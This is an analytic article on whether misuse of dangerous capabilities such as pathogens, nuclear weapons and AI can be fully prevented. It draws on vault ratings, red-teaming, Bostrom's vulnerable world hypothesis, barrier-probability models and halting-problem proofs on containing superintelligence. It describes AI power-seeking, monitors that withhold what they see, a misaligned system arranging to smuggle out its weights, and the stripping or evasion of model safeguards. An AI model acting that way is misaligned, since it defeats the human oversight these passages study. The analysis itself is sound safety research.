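# Whether Every Misuse of a Dangerous Capability Can Be Prevented

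## What preventing every misuse would mean

Misuse prevention is the effort to stop people, or machines, from using a technology to cause harm. Nearly every useful technology has some harmful use, and societies tolerate this because the harm is usually small. A driver can run down a few pedestrians, and a forger can empty a few bank accounts. But some technologies could let one person or a small group kill a large part of the population. The usual examples are engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and very capable artificial intelligence (AI). Stopping almost everyone from misusing these may not be enough, and researchers disagree about whether it is possible to do better. The best-known statement of this fear is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued invention will at some point make the ruin of civilization very likely unless the world changes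 how it governs itself.

A dangerous capability is the ability to cause mass harm, whether it lies in knowledge, materials, equipment or an AI model. A determined actor is a person, group, state or AI agent that keeps trying to cause harm after the first attempts fail. A route is one complete sequence of steps from the capability to the harm. A poisoner's route, for example, might be to choose a toxin, buy the ingredients and deliver the dose. A safeguard is a single protective measure, such as a filter on an AI model. A chokepoint is a step that nearly every route must pass through and that somebody can watch or close. Containment is all the safeguards together.

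### Three claims about prevention

The claim that society can prevent a misuse can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. The known-routes claim is that defenders can block every route they have thought of. The all-routes claim is that they can block every route that exists, including those nobody has thought of. The bounded-risk claim is that they can keep the chance of a disaster below a level they state in advance.

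Write *K* for the set of routes that defenders know and *R* for the set of all routes, so that *K* lies inside *R*. The known-routes claim covers each member of *K*, and the all-routes claim covers each member of *R*. The bounded-risk claim is an inequality:

P(at least one disaster within *T* years) ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the stated level. Blocking the whole of *R* would block *K* too and bring the risk to zero. No other inference is safe. Defenders may block all of *K* and still face a high risk, because *R* contains an easy route that some newcomer will find next year. They may also leave a member of *K* wide open and face a low risk, because hardly anyone wants to take it or because it nearly always fails.

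The claims also differ in what would settle them. One successful attack refutes the all-routes claim, but even a thousand failed attacks don't prove it, because the next attacker may try something new.

Security engineers ordinarily claim that a barrier will delay certain attacks for a stated time, as the ratings for bank vault doors show. The American standard, ULSE's *Burglary Resistant Vault Doors and Modular Panels* (2004), sorts doors by the net working time a burglar needs to get in: a quarter of an hour for Class M, half an hour for Class 1, one hour for Class 2 and two hours for Class 3. The ratings cover attack with common mechanical tools, electric tools, cutting torches or any combination of these. They do not cover explosives or the thermal lance, a burning metal bar that cuts through steel, though both are publicly known. So even the best door in the standard does not meet the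 known-routes claim, because it is rated only to delay some known attacks and the standard leaves out others. Doors for classified documents are rated in a similar way. The US Defense Department's guide, the DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to Vault Doors*, lists ten minutes of protection against forced entry, thirty minutes against covert entry and twenty hours against surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace.

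The safe trade offers no stronger guarantee because, as *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) points out, even the best safes can eventually be opened. They differ in how long this should take, what resources it needs and what evidence it leaves. Testers make generous assumptions about the burglar's skill and equipment, so a container officially rated at zero minutes may take an hour or more to open in the field. But the rating doesn't guarantee a minimum time, because a tool that nobody knew about when the safe was tested could cut the time sharply. This is an example of the gap between *K* and *R*.

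A vault door rated to resist attack for two hours protects the money if an alarm brings the police in twenty minutes, but protects it much less in an empty building over a long weekend. To turn the rating into a probability of theft, the bank has to account for the alarm, the guards, how many burglars are likely to try and what tools they have. The bank can then make a bounded-risk claim, which an insurer can price, but nobody involved says that a thief will never open the vault.

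AI developers are in a similar position, but with less precise measurements. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind aim to reduce the risk of misuse to "adequate levels". They propose to check their defences with a red team, a group of friendly attackers. Because a real attacker might put in far more effort, they would give the red team extra help, such as full knowledge of the defences. The vault test is generous to its attackers in the same way. But they concede that red-teaming measures how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, and that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Blaze attributed the vault trade's precision to its long history and fairly stable technology, and AI has neither.

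The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. This measured result is a success rate for particular attackers over a fixed number of tries. It counts directly against the known-routes claim, but it is not a probability of catastrophe.

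### Where defenders can break a route

Defenders can block a route to harm by stopping any one of its steps, so they can choose where to act. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this sequence the Misuse Chain: an actor acquires the means, the misuse causes harm by some path, and society responds. If we count making a capability and acquiring it as separate steps, there are four places to intervene.

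Defenders can act before the capability exists. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2 to make the model worse at producing them. Scientists can decline to publish a discovery, and governments can place a patent under a secrecy order. Removing a dangerous ability from a model that already has it would be better still, but Shah and colleagues say this has been technically elusive so far and would probably damage useful abilities too.

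Once a dangerous capability exists, a company that runs the model on its own servers can control access by checking who its customers are, filtering their requests and cutting off suspicious users. These controls work only if the company keeps the model's trained parameters, or weights, to itself. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that deleting a few lines of code switched off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. If that gap persists, controlling access to a capability gives defenders only months before open-weight models have it too. One careful company also achieves little alone, since an attacker can switch to a less careful company's model.

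Carrying out a harmful act usually takes more than dangerous knowledge, and chokepoints matter most at these further steps. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program for discovering drugs, and reversed its penalty for toxic molecules. Running on an ordinary 2015 laptop, it produced more than 40,000 candidate toxins within hours, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical weapons. Because the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, controls on making or obtaining such a program would have done little to stop them. But to harm anyone with these molecules, somebody would still have to buy the ingredients, make the substance and spread it. For this reason, much of the export-control system around the Chemical Weapons Convention concentrates on ingredients. Anderljung and Hazell suggest adding screening by the firms that synthesize chemicals to order.

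After a misuse, defenders can still limit the damage. Platforms take down fraudulent content, engineers patch the software that the attacker exploited, and courts punish the culprit, which discourages others. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the 2026 edition of Bengio's assessment, highlights the critical role of resilience, including stronger infrastructure and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats. The large advantage of this last stage over the others is that its measures, such as spare hospital capacity, can also help against routes to harm that nobody foresaw.

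Acting early has a cost. The further a measure stands from the harm, the less the defender knows about what the user intends; a question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from the engineer who has to secure it. Anderljung and Hazell express the trade-off as a product of ratios, which amounts to this:

harm avoided ÷ value lost = (misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm ÷ average value) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

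Suppose one request in 10,000 is a misuse, and each misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. A filter completely stops 90 per cent of misuses and 1 per cent of legitimate uses. For every 10,000 requests, it prevents, on average, as much harm as 900 ordinary uses do good, and it blocks about 100 legitimate uses. The harm it prevents is about nine times the good it blocks, so any sensible operator would install it. It still lets through one misuse in ten. That is a fine result for spam or fraud, but the filter may be useless against an act that could kill millions.

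Tightening the filter catches more misuse but also blocks more ordinary users, and only a filter that blocks all use is sure to catch every misuse. Anderljung and Hazell think restricting capabilities makes most sense when later measures work badly, the harm is great and the restriction can be well targeted. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions. Defending against a warhead is difficult and threatening retaliation risks escalation, so states try to stop the weapons from spreading. Whether to go further and give up a technology altogether is a policy decision.

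### Human attackers and AI agents

The attackers so far have been people with a dangerous tool, but a capable AI system could also be the attacker. Shah and colleagues separate the cases by who the adversary is. In misuse, the user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, while in misalignment the system itself knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. The extreme case of an AI attacker is a superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

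The usual reason for expecting a machine to be a determined actor is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to acquire them and to resist anyone in its way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend this argument against two objections. The first is that seizing extreme power has large downsides, and more specialized behaviour may serve a goal better. They reply that the downsides would be small for a sufficiently superior system, which could pursue both power and the specialized behaviour. The second is that an AI may turn out to be a bundle of habits, each triggered by its own context, with no single goal to maximize. They reply that anything worth calling general intelligence will be able to plan, and that a planner will recognize how useful power is. They call the argument credible but don't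 claim that it is established, which would take extensive empirical evidence.

Much of the reasoning about routes applies to both kinds of actor, since either needs only one open route and a defender's list of known routes may be incomplete. Many of the tools also apply to both. Shah and colleagues would treat a model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting its permissions, logging what it does and watching for anomalies. Their red-teaming applies to both as well. Testers prompt or retrain the model to attempt a stand-in for harm and observe how far it gets.

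Deterrence is harder to apply to AI systems than to people. Shah and colleagues observe that societies prevent severe violence partly by making it impossible and partly by making it unattractive, but the threat of prison has no obvious effect on software. Counting attackers also becomes harder. Unlike a thousand would-be poisoners, who differ in skill, patience and nerve, a thousand copies of one model share their strengths and blind spots, so a method that works for one may work for all. Defenders will want AI systems to carry out surveillance, but a monitor may also be misaligned and withhold what it sees. The all-routes claim faces a separate difficulty when the actor is a superintelligence, because it is much harder for a defender to imagine the options of something far cleverer than themselves than those of a human burglar.

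An AI agent is in one respect easier to guard against than a malicious person, because its developers can try to train it to have different aims. But success can make human misuse worse, since an AI that reliably does what its users want is more useful to a user who wants something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques that don't are possible in principle. The two dangers can also combine. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights.

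### Suleyman's containment problem

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, defines containment as the ability to monitor, limit, control and perhaps even shut down technologies. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. The book uses "the containment problem" to mean technology's tendency to spread widely and have effects that nobody can predict or control. Its first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and its thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible".

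The argument for the first title rests on history and incentives. Foundational technologies get cheaper and spread. Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, gives the example of the printing press. Europe had one when Gutenberg invented it and, fifty years later, about a thousand. He calls nuclear weapons only "a very partial and uneasy exception". States want both to restrain the new technologies and to lead in them, and companies expect enormous profits. Suleyman considers regulation essential, but writes in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an excerpt from the book, that it does not stop "motivated bad actors or accidents".

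Suleyman bases the second title on the stakes. He thinks the technologies could bring catastrophe if they are not contained, but that humanity is also vulnerable without them. This is a good reason to attempt containment, but it is not evidence that the attempt will succeed. A reviewer for Air University Press, the US Air Force's academic publisher, complained that the book overstates the threat and proposes measures that Suleyman admits are unrealistic.

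He does not always make clear which of the three claims he thinks is out of reach. In the excerpt he asks for "watertight answers", which sounds like the all-routes claim. A little later he says that containment is mostly a set of guardrails, and that only special cases such as rogue malware or pathogens might need a sealed box. Guardrails fit the bounded-risk claim much better, and so do the questions he suggests asking of any technology. Does it have one purpose or many? Is its price falling? Does a safe substitute exist, as one did for the CFCs once common in refrigerators? Does it depend on scarce materials or machines, as advanced chips do? From the answers, a government can judge how hard containment will be and where to look for chokepoints. The spread of printing presses is strong evidence that a general-purpose technology can't be sealed away, but weaker evidence that disasters can't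 be kept rare.

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, sets a stricter standard for superintelligence, calling for containment that is "provable" as well as robust. Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to maintain it continuously and forever. He asks how anyone can guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers, and reports that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer. He says Microsoft plans to build systems that excel in particular domains, such as medical diagnosis, and he expects these systems to be easier to contain.

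## Probability models of many actors and many barriers

Suleyman wants the containment of a superintelligence to be provable. The bounded-risk claim requires only that the probability of disaster be low enough. Researchers who have tried to calculate this probability usually get alarmingly high numbers if they start by counting the people who might want a disaster, and reassuringly low ones if they start by counting the things an attacker has to get right. Both methods use the same formula, so the dispute is about its inputs.

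### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity hasn't drawn one yet to luck rather than care.

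Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that it had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could have begged his colleagues to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have worked out the reason. No government could have confiscated all the world's metal. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

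Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that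 it is false.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types. In Type-0, a technology has a hidden danger and well-meaning people set it off by accident, as when a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter. In Type-2a, powerful states have a strong incentive to do something devastating. The Cold War might have been such a case if either side could have safely destroyed the other's missiles in a first strike. In Type-2b, many people each gain by doing a little damage, and the damage adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type-1, called "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.

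A weapon that is harder to make can threaten civilization just as much if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small atomic bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same five people could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. Ruining civilization with bombs might take hundreds of attackers, but they would not have to coordinate or even know of each other. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. This is a guess about how much people vary, although he can point to the interest that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo took in nuclear and biological weapons.

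Deterrence works on people who want to stay alive, stay free or keep what they own, so it would put off most extortionists and many of the curious. It does nothing about the apocalyptic residual, whose members have already accepted that they may be punished or killed. For a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would therefore be inadequate even if the police caught every culprit. Somebody has to physically stop these people, which leads Bostrom to consider surveillance of whole populations.

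A society could also try to have fewer such people. Bostrom thinks this would help surprisingly little, and that halving the residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastating civilization with a technology that doesn't exist yet would take one attacker or thousands. He suggests a roughly uniform prior over orders of magnitude, so that a threshold between 1 and 10 attackers is about as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. Halving the residual then helps only if the threshold lies between the new number and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, and a residual of 8,000 people is 3.9 orders of magnitude above a single person, so halving it removes 0.3 ÷ 3.9, or about 8 per cent, of the risk. For a residual of 80, halving removes about 16 per cent. This fits his view that screening staff could reduce the risk substantially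 during the first years of a technology, when only a few specialists can use it.

### Counting the willing

That estimate treats everyone in the residual as sure to succeed, and containment exists to make them fail. Let *n* be the number of attempts and *q* the chance that any one of them gets through. If the attempts are independent,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*nq*)

The product *nq* is the expected number of successes, and when *q* is small the risk depends on almost nothing else.

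If one in a million people is willing to cause a catastrophe, a world of 8 billion contains 8,000 such people. Suppose that 1 per cent of them, 80 people, have access to a dangerous capability, that each tries once, and that one success is a disaster. If containment stops 99 per cent of attempts, the expected number of successes is 0.8 and the chance of at least one is 55 per cent. If it stops 99.99 per cent, the expected number is 0.008 and the chance is under 1 per cent. A 1 per cent failure rate would be excellent for most purposes, but here it makes a disaster more likely than not. Bounded risk is still achievable, but only with a failure rate that few human institutions reach.

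Even the better system has a 33 per cent chance of letting at least one person through within fifty years if 80 new people try every year. Its reliability would also be very hard to verify. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, testers would need to make about 30,000 realistic attempts and have none succeed.

If containment already works fairly well, halving the number of willing people does much more good in this example than Bostrom's figure suggests. When containment stops 90 per cent of attempts, going from 80 attackers to 40 lowers the risk only from over 99.9 per cent to 98.5 per cent. When it stops 99 per cent, the risk falls from 55 per cent to 33 per cent, and when it stops 99.99 per cent, the risk falls by half. Bostrom's low figure fits a world in which very little stops attackers.

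### How long a civilization lasts

The physician John Sotos made repeated exposure of this kind into a model of how long civilizations survive. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses two numbers. *E* is how many people, groups or states hold a means of ending civilization, and *P* is the chance that any one of them sets it off in a given year, whether from hatred, folly, mental illness or accident. The probability that civilization survives for *y* years is

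C(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years. Sotos puts *E* at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a median of at least a thousand years, neither of them can have more than about a 0.035 per cent chance per year of ending civilization.

Sotos fears that biotechnology will make *E* much larger. To see how large, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, and found nearly 180,000 author names on five or more papers. If a few discoveries gave 10,000 such people the means to end civilization, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using it, the median survival time would be 700 years, but the risk would reach 1 per cent in ten years. In a more speculative scenario, hospitals employ a million people to engineer viruses for individual cancer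 patients. To keep the risk below 1 per cent for ten years, each person's yearly chance of ending civilization would have to be below one in a billion. He calls this perhaps impossible, given human nature.

The results depend heavily on *P*, which nobody has measured. If all 180,000 authors are counted, a *P* of one in ten million gives a median of 39 years, while one in a billion gives about 3,900. The author count is also a rough proxy for *E*, which includes only people who can make a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Sotos grants that far fewer people engineer organisms. His forecast of decades to centuries therefore assumes a breakthrough that makes killing everyone easy, as the "easy nukes" scenario does.

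He also assumes that the weapon never fails, that the first use ends civilization, and that *E* and *P* stay constant. If *E* instead grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years shrinks to about 190. Better defences would reduce *E*, since a weapon that a vaccine can stop no longer counts.

Assigning everyone the same *P* models accidents and bad impulses better than it models a determined actor. Sotos points out that somebody who acquires the means specifically to use them has a *P* of 1, and that one such person reduces the median survival time to zero. The risk then depends very little on the average temperament of 180,000 biologists, and mostly on whether any of them belongs to the apocalyptic residual and how many barriers that person still has to pass.

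Sotos offers the model as a reason nobody has heard from other civilizations in the galaxy. Under the model, only one civilization in 10^24 would still be communicating after 80 median lifetimes. The silence is weak evidence for the model, because the galaxy would be just as silent if intelligent life were extremely rare.

An article from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, applies the same arithmetic to nuclear terrorism. The investor Warren Buffett thought such an attack virtually inevitable and forbade his companies to insure against it. The article illustrates his reasoning with a 10 per cent chance of an attack each year, which gives a chance of almost 100 per cent over fifty years if the yearly chance stays the same. A 1 per cent yearly chance would give about 40 per cent over the same period. The argument for inevitability therefore depends on a yearly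 risk that is fairly large and does not fall over time.

### Twenty barriers to a terrorist's bomb

The political scientist John Mueller thinks the yearly risk of nuclear terrorism is tiny. In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) identifies 20 barriers along the route that most experts consider most likely. On this route, a group obtains highly enriched uranium with the help of corrupt insiders, builds a crude bomb in a secret machine shop, smuggles it to the target and sets it off. For example, the insiders have to stay loyal throughout the theft, and the uranium must not be bait in a police sting. Skilled technicians have to disappear from their ordinary lives without alarming their families. The finished bomb, which may weigh a ton or more, has to cross at least one border. It also has to work the first time, because nobody can test it.

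If the terrorists have an even chance at each of the 20 barriers, which Mueller considers absurdly generous to them, their chance of getting through all of them is one in 1,048,576. If they have one chance in three at each barrier, their overall chance falls to about one in 3.5 billion. A hundred separate attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to only about one in 10,000 in the first case and one in 35 million in the second.

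These figures depend heavily on how many barriers the analyst divides the plot into. Mueller says that he could have listed more barriers, and that one of his 20 could as easily be three. Splitting it that way, with even odds at each, would cut the terrorists' chances to a quarter of his figure, though the plot would be the same. Other analysts he cites use fewer barriers. Brian Jenkins counts three at even odds and gets 12.5 per cent. Michael Levi supposes ten, each of which the terrorists pass 80 per cent of the time, and gets about 10 per cent. Levi distrusts such calculations because he considers nuclear terrorism too complex and too poorly understood for the numbers to mean much. Mueller calls his own calculations tentative, or perhaps simply illustrative.

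Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found expert estimates of the annual probability of nuclear terrorism ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. The range is this wide partly because the estimates measure different things. The low figure appears to be Mueller's, which is for a single attempt, and the high one appears to come from the political scientist Graham Allison, who thought an attack more likely than not within a decade. Even when both are converted to yearly rates, assuming one attempt a year, they differ by a factor of more than 100 million. Downes and Hobbs conclude that nobody can usefully put a number on this risk. They would use the models to find where experts disagree, and then research those points.

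Experts disagree about how much protection remains after a theft. There is decent evidence that the first barriers are high. In a later chapter for the Cato Institute, Mueller reports that all known thefts of highly enriched uranium add up to less than 16 pounds, while a crude one-kiloton bomb needs more than 100. Nearly all the thieves were caught trying to sell, and none had a buyer lined up. No group is known to have got past these first barriers, so there is no record of how groups fare at the later ones. The nuclear-security analysts Bunn and Wier studied the physics of building a bomb and concluded that there would be little reason to be confident that a highly capable group with enough material would fail. Two senior physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, whom the Cato Institute chapter cites, think that a terrorist group could hardly build one.

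The disagreement matters for policy. Mueller's first five barriers are about getting the uranium. At even odds for each of the 15 remaining barriers, a group that had cleared those five would still have only one chance in 33,000 of succeeding. If Bunn and Wier are right, its chances could be much better, and most of the world's safety depends on guarding the material. Twenty weak barriers and a single very strong one can give the same overall probability, but they call for different responses once someone has stolen a hundred pounds of uranium. Mueller also favours securing and counting the stocks, so the two sides agree on that measure.

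Mueller's chain describes only one route. He considers two others, stealing a finished bomb and receiving one as a gift from a state, and argues that each replaces many moderate barriers with one or two enormous ones. But any estimate of the chance of a disaster has to include every route, and attackers will look for the short ones. The hijackers of September 2001 needed 19 men, simple weapons they could legally carry on board, some flight training and an airline policy of cooperating with hijackers. Mueller compares their plot with an atomic one to show how much harder the atomic one would be, and their attack also shows that a group can do great damage by picking a route with few barriers.

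### One attempt and many

On 12 October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton during the Conservative Party conference. The Home Secretary told Parliament that the purpose was to kill most of the Cabinet (Hansard 1984). The blast killed five people and wrecked Margaret Thatcher's bathroom but left her unhurt, according to the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016). In a statement reprinted in the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, the IRA told her "we only have to be lucky once" and said she would always have to be lucky.

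Levi says almost the reverse about nuclear terrorism: the terrorists have to succeed at every stage, and the defence needs to succeed only once. Both remarks are correct. Levi is talking about the stages of one attempt, and the IRA was talking about a series of attempts. If an attacker passes each of *k* barriers with probability *p* and there are *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is

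1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*n*

Levi's point is in the exponent *k* and the IRA's in the exponent *n*. The table applies the formula to ten barriers.

| Chance of passing each barrier | One attempt | Six attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 3.6% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 16% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 49% | over 99.9% |

Raising the pass rate at each barrier from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the risk over 100 attempts from 9 per cent to 94 per cent. No expert could reliably tell those two rates apart for a plot that nobody has carried out, so reasonable people can look at the same barriers and disagree about whether disaster is unlikely or nearly certain.

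The same sensitivity makes uplift dangerous. Uplift is how much a tool raises a user's chance of completing a harmful task. A tool that raised the chance of success at each of ten steps from 0.5 to 0.7 might seem to help only modestly at any one step, but it would make a single attempt at the whole task 29 times as likely to succeed. If the tool improved only one step, the attempt would be 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

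Defence in depth places several barriers in series, so that harm requires all of them to fail. An attacker's chance of success then falls exponentially with the number of barriers. If an attempt has even odds of passing each barrier, every new barrier halves the attacker's chance, so three or four more are enough to offset a tenfold increase in attempts. Keeping the risk from 100 attempts below 1 per cent takes 14 barriers if the chance of passing each one is 0.5, or 26 if it is 0.7. This is the best argument that containment can keep disasters rare without being perfect.

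It also shows why Bostrom and Mueller can both be right. Mueller describes many barriers to building a nuclear weapon, which exist mainly because of the physics of uranium. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines different physics that would remove most of those barriers, and he agrees that we were lucky in the real world. Because they depend so much on physics, the twenty barriers to a uranium bomb are no evidence that the next dangerous technology will have even five.

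### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula multiplies the probabilities of passing each barrier, which assumes that passing one is independent of passing the next. The assumption fails when attackers differ in skill. Suppose that nine attackers in ten pass each of ten barriers 45 per cent of the time, and that the tenth passes each 95 per cent of the time. The average at each barrier is still 50 per cent, but an attacker picked at random now has a 6 per cent chance of passing all ten, instead of 0.1 per cent. Nearly all of that 6 per cent comes from the one skilled attacker. A corrupt guard who can open several doors has a similar effect.

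Mueller admits that his barriers may not be strictly independent, but replies that he could make his estimate of one in 3.5 billion a thousand times higher and it would still be only one in 3.5 million. That may not be enough. If attackers have, on average, an even chance of passing each of his 20 barriers, the mixture of attackers just described raises the chance of passing them all from one in a million to 3.6 per cent, a factor of nearly 40,000. It is doubtful that any terrorist group has been as good at nuclear smuggling as the most capable attackers in that mixture, but a state's intelligence service might be.

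Attempts can also depend on each other, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. If a hundred attackers all use the same method, and it has a 2.8 per cent chance of working against the defences, they will probably all fail together. The chance that any of them succeeds is 2.8 per cent, compared with 94 per cent if their attempts were independent. The same goes for a hundred identical copies of an AI model, though if the method does work, all of them may succeed.

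The number of attempts is uncertain, but for nuclear terrorism it is probably small. BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, a think tank's note on a model by Matthew Bunn, lists his inputs as two plausible groups, each with a 30 per cent chance per year of trying to acquire a weapon. That makes six attempts in a decade, for which the table gives risks between 0.6 and 49 per cent. Attempts against a chatbot's safeguards take almost no money or effort by comparison. In the *International AI Safety Report*, skilled attackers had about even odds of succeeding within ten tries. If those tries were independent and equally good, each had roughly a 7 per cent chance, and a patient attacker could make a hundred.

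The "lucky once" argument also depends on attackers being able to try again after they fail. An attacker who has a 1 per cent chance each time and can try forever will eventually succeed. If every failure brings a 50 per cent chance of capture, the same attacker's lifetime chance of success drops to about 2 per cent. In the example of the 80 people, if containment stops 99 per cent of attempts, the risk that at least one person succeeds is 55 per cent when each tries once. It rises to 80 per cent when they keep trying until the police catch them, with the same 50 per cent chance of capture after each failure. Arrest is therefore one of the most valuable safeguards, even though it comes after the attempt and does not deter the people it removes.

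The Irish Examiner notes that police caught the man who planted the Brighton bomb and that he went to prison. But the IRA's boast was about the organization, which could send somebody else. Atomic terrorists would have more to lose, and few people would take the risk. Mueller observes that a group whose plot failed could lose all its money, and its members could lose their lives.

Finally, the formula keeps *p* constant, but real defenders learn. Mueller expects each foiled plot to expose weaknesses that the authorities then fix. If an attack starts with a 2.8 per cent chance of success and each failure reduces that chance by a twentieth, the total risk over 100 attempts is 43 per cent instead of 94 per cent, and it hardly rises with further attempts. An attack therefore need not eventually succeed if its chances shrink fast enough. But attackers learn too. If their chance of success starts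 at 0.1 per cent and grows by a fiftieth after each failure, the total risk over 100 attempts is 26 per cent instead of 9 per cent.

Whether attackers or defenders learn faster depends partly on how similar the attempts are. Sotos argues that biology may allow a very large number of different attacks, each needing its own defence, much as hackers collect software flaws that the makers haven't found. If so, learning from one attack would do little to stop the next. For this reason, Downes and Hobbs want more study of how terrorists make decisions and adapt to new security measures, which models with a fixed chain of barriers leave out.

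Groups sometimes adapt to barriers by settling for a weaker weapon. The Cato Institute chapter quotes a memo, found on an al-Qaeda laptop seized in 2004, that advised members to use what was available rather than waste time despairing over what was out of reach. Barriers that push a group from an atomic bomb to ordinary explosives do not stop it from attacking, but they make the worst attack it can manage far smaller.

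## Proofs that no check can catch every dangerous case

A single barrier that never failed would prevent misuse however many attempts were made. For software, that barrier would be a check that inspects any program before it runs, or any request before an AI model answers it, and is always right about whether harm will follow. Several mathematical proofs show that no such check can exist, each under its own assumptions. The proofs are correct, but they rule out less than the papers' titles suggest.

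### Questions no program can always answer

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question decidable if a single program can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every possible input. Whether a number is even is decidable. The best-known undecidable question, called the halting problem, is whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, since a program that is still going after a year may stop tomorrow or never.

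Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in the 1930s that no program solves the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. The usual proof starts by supposing that a program called Halts does solve it. A programmer could then use Halts to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and runs Halts to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running for ever if Halts outputs yes and stopping if Halts outputs no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore runs for ever if Halts outputs that it will stop, and stops if Halts outputs that it won't. Halts is wrong either way, so no program can be right about every case.

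Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every other question about a program's behaviour. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no program can always tell which are which. For example, no program can decide for every password checker whether it accepts exactly one password. Questions about a program's text can still be easy. A simple search shows whether the text contains the word "delete", but no check can determine for every program whether it will ever delete anything.

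### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply these ideas to a superintelligence. Perfect containment, as they define it, needs a function Harm(program, input) that always finishes and correctly reports whether the run would harm humans. A control function then blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it otherwise. They prove that nobody can write Harm:

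1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T is cut off from the outside world. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops on I. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

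The proof extends a result about programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any other program on any input and that at least one action open to it harms humans. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

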